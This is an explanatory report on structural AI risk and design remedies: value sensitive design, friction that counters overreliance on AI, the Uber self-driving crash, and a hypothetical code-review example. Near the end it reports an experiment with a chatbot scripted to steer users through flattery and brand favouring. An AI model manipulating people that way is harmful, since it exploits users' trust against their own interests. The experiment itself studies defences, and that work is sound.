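# Redesigning what AI systems make easy as a remedy for structural risk

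## Structural risk, affordances and the case for redesign

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from incentives and conditions that AI may create or that people may build it under. It can cause harm even when nobody misuses a system and nothing malfunctions. One proposed remedy is to change what AI systems make easy or hard to do, in the hope that many small changes in behaviour add up to safer conditions for everyone. Designers have several ways to attempt this. Value sensitive design builds stated human values into a technology. Friction by design deliberately adds time, effort or cost to an action. In mediation-aware design, designers predict how a product will change the people who use it and adjust the product accordingly.

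### What makes a risk structural

The idea entered the AI debate in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the website Lawfare (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, such as faked videos for political disruption, and accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Their example of what this leaves out is the European railway network of 1914, where the trains ran as intended and no one misused them. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and this pushed states with largely defensive aims into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways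 mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. They assume that in many situations, better behaviour by one agent would leave the risk roughly unchanged.

The influence runs in two directions. In one, AI changes the conditions in which people act. If AI helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other state may fear for its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and any fighting that follows need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this scenario but said its plausibility was uncertain. They also gave more everyday economic examples. AI may favour large firms over small ones, make it attractive to replace workers with machines, and make personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

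Existing conditions also shape how people build AI. Competition, cost and career worries can lead well-meaning people to choose a riskier design or use, a push called structural pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, and that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, so developers do not bear all of it. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, expected firms to release models even when they know internally that outsized harm is probable. This is one person's forecast, but it is the kind of behaviour the theory predicts. Influence can also run in both directions, and *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds a category for harmful feedback loops between AI systems and the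 social structures around them.

Structural risk overlaps with misuse and accidents. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective an analyst can take on any risk, including one that looks like a plain accident. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, and more sense to ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it. A single general fix is also unlikely. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes structural risks as a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk often needs its own approach, and concentrates on misuse and misalignment instead.

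### The Uber test car

The main illustration of conditions shaping AI is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

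Nine months after that article, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published findings that complicate the story. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two separate braking systems. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency brake, which shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them. Uber had also programmed its software to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to step in, but was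 streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause, and blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for several contributing failures.

Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification (vehicle, bicycle, unknown object) and dropped the tracking history each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision already required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. Volvo's brake would probably have done better had it been available. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's path, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the British centre Thatcham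 Research found much the same using a real car and a crash dummy on a closed course.

The motive is less clear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version matches a Business Insider investigation based on internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees of the unit. In November 2017 a member of the product team circulated a document limiting a coming demonstration to one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. The timing suggests a connection, but the engineers gave safety as their reason, writing that a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash if the operator did not take over and nearby drivers were not paying attention.

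The case therefore supports a weaker claim than the one it usually illustrates. Uber made the decision amid career and market pressure, but that pressure shows more plainly in other choices that employees described, such as cutting the operators in each car from two to one, which let Uber log more miles with the same staff. Neither the investigators nor the reporters established that this pressure, rather than worry about false alarms, led Uber to disable the brakes. Uber's later conduct does favour the structural reading. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's emergency brake on. The company could apparently remove the technical obstacle once it had a strong enough reason.

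### Affordances and technological mediation

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, and more or less easy, for a particular user in a particular setting. The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a book chapter from 1979, invented the noun for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knee is lower than an adult's, so a ledge can be a seat for one and not for the other. Don Norman brought the word into design in 1988, in a book that grew out of Norman's struggles with British water taps, light switches and doors. In a later essay, *Affordances and Design*, Norman regretted not having written "perceived affordance". A person can click anywhere on a screen; what concerns the designer is whether the person thinks that a click on that spot will do something useful.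 Not every technical improvement alters an affordance. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) draws the line at what people can do: a change that lets a citizen contest a decision crosses it, and a change that only makes predictions more accurate does not. (Some AI safety work, including *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), uses "affordances" in another sense, for the resources open to an AI system itself, such as internet access.)

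Technological mediation is the way a technology shapes what its users perceive, do and value. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, separates its effects on perception from its effects on action. An ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, an indicator of the risk of Down's syndrome, so expectant parents come to see the pregnancy in terms of health, disease and prevention. Technologies also invite some actions and inhibit others. A speed bump slows drivers by its physical presence, rather than by its meaning as a road sign does. A household that buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up regularly eating instant meals separately. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, argues that this ease also leads people to value eating alone more. Such effects are hard to foresee because they depend on how people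 use a product. The telephone, for example, began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing. Verbeek nonetheless wants designers to anticipate these effects.

Critics have long complained that this kind of analysis stops at the individual user and overlooks power, institutions and history. If they are right, it is a poor tool for structural problems. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, respond with the case of people who ask a chatbot to describe them. Users edit these descriptions, share them and test them on others, and some of the uses become common standards for how people present themselves. On this view, private use already helps shape a shared world. That is a reason to think that product design can have collective effects, but it leaves open how large they are and whether a designer can steer them.

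### From cheap actions to shared conditions

AI makes some actions easy, many people take them, and their combined effect changes everyone's incentives. The case for redesign is that changing which actions are easy might change that effect.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses misinformation as an example. Language models make it easier to produce false material in bulk, which gives people with bad motives more reason to do so. As this material spreads, readers find it harder to trust anything they see online, and a society with little trust has more trouble coordinating in a crisis. A product that made bulk production slow or expensive would act at the start of this chain, long before public trust needed repair. The pattern is older than computers. Gibson observed that people reshape their surroundings to change what those surroundings afford them, and that in making life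 easier for themselves they have made it harder for most other animals.

Decent evidence from outside AI links ease to behaviour. Tollon grades affordances by force, from those that invite an action to those that demand it, and gives the example of workplace pensions in the United Kingdom. When the default changed from opting in to opting out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%, on the figure Tollon cites, without the pension itself having to improve.

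The last link is much weaker. People who lose one easy action may find another, and whatever made the first attractive is still there. *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (2026) describes the difficulty using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. The paper sorts uses of AI in health care into those that save effort, those that make behaviour easier to observe, and those that change the rules and rewards. Only the third kind can reliably move a group out of an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by acting differently alone. A tool might save every clinician time without changing the overall outcome.

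This model is deliberately minimal, so it shows that local gains can fail to add up, but not how often they do. The problem it raises also has a partial answer, because a redesign that adds enough effort to a harmful action changes the rewards as well as the workflow. But the rewards change only for people who cannot switch the redesign off or move to a product without it.

### Effect, survival and reach

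Any proposed redesign therefore raises three questions. Does it change behaviour (effect)? Does it stay in the product despite competition, cost or career pressure (survival)? Does it lower total risk, counting people and firms that never adopted it and any harm that has moved elsewhere (reach)?

A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Volvo's emergency brake was effective in simulation and on a test track, but it did not survive Uber's conversion of the car. Survival does not guarantee reach either, since a brake that one company keeps does not make another company's cars safer. Researchers can often test effect in an hour-long experiment, but testing survival takes months or years of watching a product on the market. Measuring reach requires data from more than one firm, which may be why there is less evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report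 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited.

### Two firms and a hundred changes a week

In a hypothetical case, two rival software firms, A and B, write code with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Each firm merges 100 agent-written changes a week into the product its customers use. Staff need 30 minutes to review each change properly, so reviewing everything takes 50 hours a week, more than one full-time engineer works. Clicking "approve" after a glance takes a few seconds, so the firm that skips proper review ships sooner.

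Nobody here is malicious, and the agents may be very good. But now and then an agent writes a change with a flaw that half an hour of reading would have exposed. An engineer who approves it without that reading is guilty of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the engineer could have found that out. Customers can see which firm released a feature first but cannot easily tell which firm read its code. When a flaw leaks someone's data, some of the harm falls on people who never chose between A and B.

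Better agents will not necessarily solve the problem. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI and whether to check its work. In the model, a more capable AI can lower the quality of a worker's output as well as raise it. The paper also considers two other remedies for an employer, changing what workers gain from a successful result and paying them directly for checking.

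A designer would look at the approve button in the review software. Suppose the company that sells this software to both firms makes the button stay inactive until the engineer has written a sentence on what the change does and what could go wrong. Engineers might read more closely, or they might paste in the same sentence for every change. Firm A might keep the setting on, or turn it off as soon as Firm B beats it to a release. If A keeps it on and B turns it off, fewer flawed changes may reach the public, or A's customers may move to B.

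## Value sensitive design

The company that sells the review software has to decide what an engineer must do to use its approve button. Value sensitive design (VSD) gives designers a procedure for such decisions. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have developed it since the mid-1990s, and researchers have used it on heart implants, city-planning software and a collection of interviews from the Rwanda genocide tribunal. In VSD, a "value" is whatever is important to people in their lives, with a focus on ethics.

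### Stakeholders and investigations

Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, describe 14 techniques, the first of which is to list the people a system will affect. These include direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but feel its effects. For example, if a phone app gives passengers live bus information, the passengers are direct stakeholders and the bus drivers are indirect ones. A person can be both, like a planner who runs a simulation of their own city. Indirect effects can spread a long way, so Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list as many indirect groups as they can. Designers then give priority to groups that the system affects strongly, especially where a moral issue arises, and to large groups that it affects somewhat.

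The rest of the work consists of three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers work out who the stakeholders are, how the technology could help or harm them, and what a word like "privacy" means in this setting. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys and experiments to find out what the stakeholders think. In technical investigations, they study how existing technology supports or hinders a value, or build something new to support it. Designers can do these in any order and are supposed to repeat them, so that they can revise their original definition of a value if, for example, a prototype fails.

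A project on the security of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators shows how the parts of value sensitive design work together. The researchers made rough mock-ups of ways to protect an implant from tampering, including a bracelet printed with the device's password, a barcode tattoo, and the same tattoo in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. They showed these to patients with heart implants, asked how they would feel about living with each one, and discarded the options that patients found objectionable.

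### From conflicting values to a specification

VSD researchers call a conflict between values a value tension. For example, a phone app that lets parents follow a teenager's movements may make the teenager safer but reduce their privacy. One technique for resolving such tensions is "value dams and flows". Designers first remove any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly object (the dams), then favour the remaining options that a good share of people find appealing (the flows). In practice the threshold for a dam has been about 7–10% of stakeholders, although Friedman and colleagues call the right figure an open research question. The team behind the parent–teen project used the technique to decide when an app should not collect certain data about teenagers.

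Engineers cannot program a value such as privacy directly. In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposed a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm turns the value into an instruction, and a requirement turns the instruction into something engineers can build and check. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) imagine a tax office that wants software to select returns for fraud checks. If the value is freedom from bias, a norm might forbid the software to single people out by ethnicity. The requirements would then bar ethnicity as an input, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

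Designers can also work up the hierarchy by asking which value a feature serves. Logic does not determine the result in either direction. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* quotes Van de Poel's remark that the process "is hardly deductive". One value can lead to several specifications, and the designer has to choose among them.

### Applying the method to the approve button

In the code-review example, the direct stakeholders are the engineers at Firms A and B who review changes and the managers who configure the review software. The firms' customers are indirect stakeholders because they use the finished product but never see the review software. Anyone whose data the product holds is also an indirect stakeholder, including people who chose neither firm. People harmed by faulty software therefore count as stakeholders, and they belong near the top of the list because the harm can be serious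 and raises a moral issue.

Consulting the people a future leak would harm is harder, because there are no victims to interview yet. Friedman and colleagues accept advocates where a group cannot speak for itself, so the vendor might talk to a consumer organisation or to people affected by an earlier breach.

The hierarchy could then produce requirements like these:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
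|---|---|---|
| Welfare of people whose data the product holds | An engineer reads every change that touches personal data | The button stays inactive on those changes until the engineer opens each altered file and writes what could go wrong |
| Accountability | A named person can explain why a change went out | The software stores the engineer's explanation with the change |
| Engineers' privacy | Managers do not grade staff by reading speed | The software reports reading times for whole teams only |
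| Calmness | Nobody has to review more than a person can read with care | The software assigns each engineer at most ten changes a day |

At 30 minutes a change, ten changes take five hours, so each firm would need two engineers on review to get through its 100 changes a week. It is useful to know how much staff time the redesign would take before anyone builds it. But the table is one of many possible specifications, and another designer could start from the same values and ask for a second reviewer or automated tests.

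The vendor could also reach opposite conclusions from dams and flows depending on whom it surveys. Suppose it surveys 200 engineers and 20 of them strongly object to the locked button. That is 10%, enough to make the lock a dam, so the vendor removes it. Now suppose it also surveys 200 people whose data the firms hold, none of whom mind the lock and 100 of whom strongly object to one-click approval. In the combined group, 5% strongly object to the lock and 25% to one-click approval, so the vendor keeps the lock and removes one-click approval.

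### Systems that change after the design is finished

Machine learning makes the method harder to apply. In Umbrello and van de Poel's example, the tax office trains a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from data. Even if the network is barred from using ethnicity and postcodes, it may learn to treat one group more harshly because the training data were skewed, because the officials whose decisions it copied were biased, or through some pattern that nobody foresaw. People who inspect the network may be unable to see the bias. As the network keeps learning, it may also "disembody" a value, or lose one that its designers built in. Umbrello and van de Poel do not think the problem is hopeless, since the tax office could, for example, train the network to select cases fairly as well as to catch fraud.

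They propose three changes to VSD. The first takes norms from seven published principles for socially beneficial AI, which include testing a system in small steps and guarding against people who game its inputs. The second separates the values a system promotes from the values it must respect. Designers pursue promoted values, such as public health, as far as they can, while respected values, such as human autonomy, set limits no design may cross. The third extends VSD over the whole life of the system, so designers keep monitoring it after release and redesign it when something goes wrong.

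Umbrello and van de Poel's worked example is Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020 to collect volunteers' health data from phones and smartwatches. Technical choices such as pseudonyms can address part of the privacy problem. But employers might start to require such an app, and users of contact-tracing apps might feel safe and stop keeping their distance, or switch off their phones to hide a meeting. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that designers can hardly predict such behaviour without trials that start very small and grow, as drug trials do. They applied their process to the app after its launch, so the case illustrates the steps but does not test whether following them would have produced a better app.

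The argument for monitoring is strong in the case of the approve button. Suppose both firms switch to a newer agent that writes a fluent summary of each change, and engineers begin pasting that summary into the box. The design would still meet every requirement in the table, but hardly anyone would be reading the code. The vendor would notice only if it kept checking, perhaps by planting known flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would have to pay for that work every year, and its customers might not welcome the results.

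### A pressure that nobody chose

VSD starts from what stakeholders value, so it can miss structural risk. Suppose the vendor interviews everyone at both firms. The engineers want to read the code, the managers want them to read it, and both chief executives say a leak would be a disaster. The vendor would find almost no value tension, yet A and B may both still approve changes at a glance to keep up with each other. A list of stakeholders and their values leaves out how each firm's choice depends on the other's, because that dependence is not a value anyone holds.

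Other parts of VSD come closer. Designers can write value scenarios, which are short stories about what happens when a technology spreads, stays in use for years and affects a whole system. In one such story, B could turn off the lock and A could follow a month later. An interviewer could also ask engineers what stops them from reading, and the pressure would then appear as a tension between care and speed within one person. So VSD can describe structural pressure if the designer thinks to look for it, but it has no way to work out how A's best choice depends on B's.

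Relieving the pressure is even harder. Friedman and colleagues encourage designers to redesign rules and policies along with the technology. In a similar case they describe, a VSD team built a shared store of code and knowledge for a large software company, where people who asked questions and people who answered them both worried about their reputations. The team combined technical features, such as anonymous posts, with management policies on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews, and together these achieved a good balance. But that company's managers controlled both the software and the reviews, and nobody has such control over both Firms A and B. The vendor comes closest because it sells to both. It could write the lock into its licence, much as another VSD team drafted a licence addendum to protect privacy in location-tracking software, but Firm B could still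 buy its review software elsewhere.

Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, found this blind spot across the field. They reviewed 18 approaches to ethical design and rated how much freedom each assumes designers have. Twelve, including VSD, assumed a high degree of freedom and six a moderate degree. None started from the view that culture and institutions largely determine what designers do. Donia and Shaw argue that these approaches therefore overlook the possibility that designers might try to change the influences on them. The ratings are judgements about a hand-picked set of well-cited frameworks, and the one for VSD seems a little harsh given its interest in policy and law. Donia and Shaw admit that the omission is understandable, because a method that assumed designers had no freedom would have nobody to advise. Still, an engineer at Uber in 2017 could have completed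 every VSD exercise and faced the same upcoming demonstration.

### Ranking values

Critics have long complained that VSD lacks an ethical theory for ranking values. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it risks the naturalistic fallacy, inferring what ought to be from what is. A survey may show that engineers value speed, but not how much weight speed deserves. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* adds that VSD gives designers no way to justify a trade-off between values. The vendor would soon face this problem, because it must decide whether fewer leaks justify 50 hours of reading a week.

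Friedman and her co-author David Hendry have replied that moral debate is full of disagreement anyway, and that leaving the theory open makes VSD adaptable. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a researcher who used the ethics of care to design healthcare robots. Other writers specify what VSD leaves open. Capability sensitive design takes its standard from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that everyone should have access to ten central capabilities. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* instead looks for a fair procedure for deliberation, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen.

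For a dissertation, Bednar had students examine a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine platform from different ethical perspectives. Utilitarian thinking produced many ideas about values, while virtue ethics drew attention to good character. The choice of theory therefore affects the results of VSD, but people who disagree about the results can go on to disagree about the theory.

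Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction between promoted and respected values is a more usable partial answer. The vendor could require every version to preserve some minimum of careful reading, then make the software as fast as possible within that limit. Someone still has to set the minimum. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, from March 2026, repeats the complaint that a method built on stakeholders' input cannot easily distinguish defensible values from mere preferences.

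### Power over the design

VSD's founders concede that the method does not yet deal properly with power. In their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry listed "accounting for power" among VSD's grand challenges and wrote that how best to do so "remains an open question". Low-level employees may have little control over a system they work with every day, and Friedman and colleagues had already advised designers to let them contribute with as little personal risk as possible. They added that it is easier to insist on hearing from these employees when a project openly commits itself to certain values. This advice would help a junior engineer who wants to tell the vendor that the team leader expects everyone to click through, but it would not change what the team leader expects.

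Control over a design may also lie outside the firm. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021), in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, point out that most software depends on other companies' software, and that those companies limit what a designer can do.

Their first factor is how centralised the ecosystem is. Apple can change the rules for iPhone apps alone, whereas a change to a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central owner, needs the consent of several groups. After a thief took about $55 million on the Ethereum blockchain, its core developers issued an update that reversed the theft. Most network operators adopted it, but a minority kept the old version, so Ethereum split into two ledgers.

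Whether the designer works on the core of the ecosystem or at its edge also matters. In 2017 Apple stopped iPhone apps from reading the hardware addresses of nearby network devices, because some apps were using them to work out users' locations without permission. The change protected privacy but also broke legitimate apps that offered network services, and the developers of those apps had no say in the decision. The remaining factors are timing and phase. A company can use its power before a design exists, through technical interfaces that make the design impossible, or afterwards, by refusing to let an app into its store. Power can also affect every phase of VSD, from defining a value to judging whether the product succeeded.

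Jacobs and colleagues conclude that meaningful VSD is "virtually non-viable" for developers at the edge of a centralised platform, because the platform's owner mostly defines what privacy means there. They are more hopeful about the core, where one value-sensitive decision can shape every app that depends on it. Apple's later prompt asking users whether an app may track them is another such decision. They doubt that a single framework for handling power is possible, and they assign some of the work, including dealing with near-monopolies, to regulators.

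The review software may well be at the edge of the system, running as an add-on to the platform where both firms store their code. If so, it can lock the approve button only if the platform lets add-ons block a change. If the platform has an administrator's override, a manager at Firm A could use it to get round the lock on release day. Making the same redesign in the platform itself would reach Firm A, Firm B and every other firm that stores its code there, so the platform is the better place for the redesign if its owner can be persuaded.

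### How often projects reach a working system

Few published VSD projects build anything. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched the academic literature from 1996 to 2016 and read 219 papers. Of these, 106 applied none of the three investigations and 63 only analysed what various values mean. Only 17, about 8%, developed a technology using all three. Four of the 17, including a project on browser cookies, reported going back over an earlier investigation. Seven acknowledged that values might conflict, but the only structured method any of them used to resolve a conflict was dams and flows.

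These figures understate VSD's use if companies apply it without publishing, and some of the other papers were never meant to build anything. The larger problem for judging redesign is that the review provides little evidence of the finished technology's effects and none of how long or how widely it was used. Winkler and Spiekermann checked whether each project identified stakeholders, defined values and proposed technical measures, but not whether the resulting technology changed anyone's behaviour or stayed in use. They called for best practices that researchers evaluate for long-term effects.

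Cociancig and Heuer found 37 studies, published up to the end of 2024, that applied VSD to an AI system without altering the method. Of these, 21 carried out all three investigations, but a technical investigation need not produce a working system. In many studies, the researchers wrote only that they had "translated" values into requirements, without explaining how, and in some they tested a prototype on users but left the redesign for later. Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating any phase. That is a poor sign for Umbrello and van de Poel's whole-life monitoring, which involves repeating the process for as long as the system is in use. However, the review excluded studies that modified VSD, so it would not include teams that followed Umbrello and van de Poel's version.

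Only one of the 37 studies mentioned generative AI. A more recent experiment, reported in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), draws on VSD without following all of it. Eighteen professional designers had 20 minutes to imagine an AI product for designers three years in the future. Each chose one value to centre the design on and used a generative AI tool to develop ideas. The designers were better at spotting possible harms than at describing what fulfilling their chosen value would look like. They also worried that assumptions built into the AI tool, such as a preference for efficiency, would carry over into their designs. The vendor's own designers could have the same problem if they asked an AI model to redesign the approve button and it suggested ways to make approval faster.

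## Friction that makes users think before relying on AI

The locked approve button is an example of friction by design, because its designer made approving changes take more effort so that engineers would do it more carefully. A team can arrive at such a feature by working through its stakeholders' values and still not know whether it will change anyone's behaviour. Researchers have been testing this in experiments since 2021. Friction can make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI, but it also slows them down. Several versions have had no detectable benefit, and in daily use people learn to click through the friction.

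### What counts as friction

Some friction, such as a cap or a fee, limits how much people send. A cognitive forcing function is instead meant to make a user think about a task before accepting an AI's answer. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) define friction similarly, as a deliberate design element that increases the "time, effort, or cognitive load of accessing an AI-generated output" by prompting conscious thought about the task.

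Bad usability also makes users work, but on the interface instead of the task. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, a perspective article, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) distinguish useful friction, which directs attention to the task, from clutter and slow loading, which use up attention without serving the task. Designers who try to add useful friction can easily make a system harder to use instead. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, describe ideas they rejected, including shaking the text of a chatbot's reply, capitalising letters at random and replacing some of the nouns with symbols. These slowed readers down, but only by making the reply hard to read.

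A nudge can change behaviour without adding effort. One example is a warning beside an AI's answer, which the reader can simply ignore. It is useful to distinguish nudges from friction, although Collins and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. In one recent experiment, a plain warning changed behaviour, but a warning that added friction by requiring a reply had no detectable effect.

Sellers also add effort on purpose. A company may let customers subscribe with one click but require them to phone to cancel. That obstacle protects the company's revenue, but a customer who thinks carefully about cancelling will still want to cancel. A reasonable test is whether the people who bear the consequences of a decision would want the extra effort, and the locked button would probably pass it.

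Chen and Gero drew on 24 recent papers to collect 73 designs that add effort for users. Most of these designs do at least one of three things: ask the user to contribute something, restrict access to content, or change the output, for example by replacing an answer with a question.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Both experts and beginners overrely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists could do the task, so most of the drop is due to overreliance.

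Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain such results with dual-process theory, which holds that people make most decisions by fast rules of thumb and only occasionally use slow analysis, because analysis takes effort. People who work with an AI form a general view of how good it is and stop judging its answers one by one. Explanations often fail to help, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

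Medicine had a similar problem before AI, since many diagnostic errors come from biased thinking rather than missing knowledge. Clinicians have tried checklists, "time-outs" before a diagnosis, and a rule that the doctor must explicitly exclude an alternative. Each has a counterpart in software. A pause gives users time to form their own hypothesis before they see the AI's. Answering first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, and having to write a justification may help them notice when they lack one.

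*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, and that forcing functions change the effort required. This suggests why some friction fails. If a user can satisfy the software with a meaningless sentence, accepting the AI's answer blindly still takes much less effort than checking it.

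### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing functions into research on AI advice. They analysed results from 199 of the participants they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

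Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately with an explanation, and some of them also saw how confident the AI was. The rest had one of three forcing functions: they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The three did about equally well, so the table combines them.

| Correct choice of the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
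|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for participants with forcing functions. Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but they did not significantly improve performance across all questions combined. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did far better.

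If forcing helped people when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall, it must have hurt them when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* criticizes forcing for also lowering people's reliance on correct advice. As a rough estimate from the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with explanations and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the advice was right. Because right advice was three times as common, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

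The balance gets worse as AI improves. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong once in a hundred answers, forcing would spoil about 26 good decisions for every bad one it prevented. The estimate rests on small and noisy differences, and people may behave differently with a better AI. Still, it suggests that friction on every answer makes sense only where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a good answer. That is often true of software that holds personal data, where rejecting a sound change wastes an hour but approving a flawed one may expose thousands of people's data.

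Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants who liked or trusted their version of the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. People found the forcing designs more complex, but their dislike of them was fairly mild. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that chance could explain. A company that chose designs by asking users would probably drop the forcing functions, but these figures do not suggest that customers would object strongly if it kept them.

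### Written replies and AI-made plans

Later experiments tested friction on the longer, more open-ended tasks people now use AI for, and the results have been weaker. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools show before they start work. Each of 214 participants worked through five writing tasks and received an AI-generated plan and draft for each. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans.

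One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The first group accepted the fewest faulty plans, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The assumptions group did significantly better than the group that imagined a step failing, but not significantly better than the control group, who clicked "Proceed". When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower in the assumptions group than in the control group. Participants found the two questions together most helpful, although the combination had no detectable advantage over either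 question alone or no question.

*AI Watchdog* (August 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with a clearer null result for friction. Researchers asked 150 people to plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. With no protection, people went along with 71.7% of the choices the chatbot steered them towards. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, their compliance was not detectably different from that of people with no protection.

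The researchers suggest that writing a reply may use up attention that people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that more effort means more protection. It is also a reason for designers to test the plain warning before adding a text box, since the warning takes much less of the user's time.

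### Friction for some questions only

Designers can reduce the drawbacks of friction by adding it only where people need the AI least. Collins and colleagues gave 100 participants 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see a language model's answer. In the friction group, people who had beaten the model on a topic in a short warm-up quiz had to click a second button, shown next to a message comparing their score with the model's.

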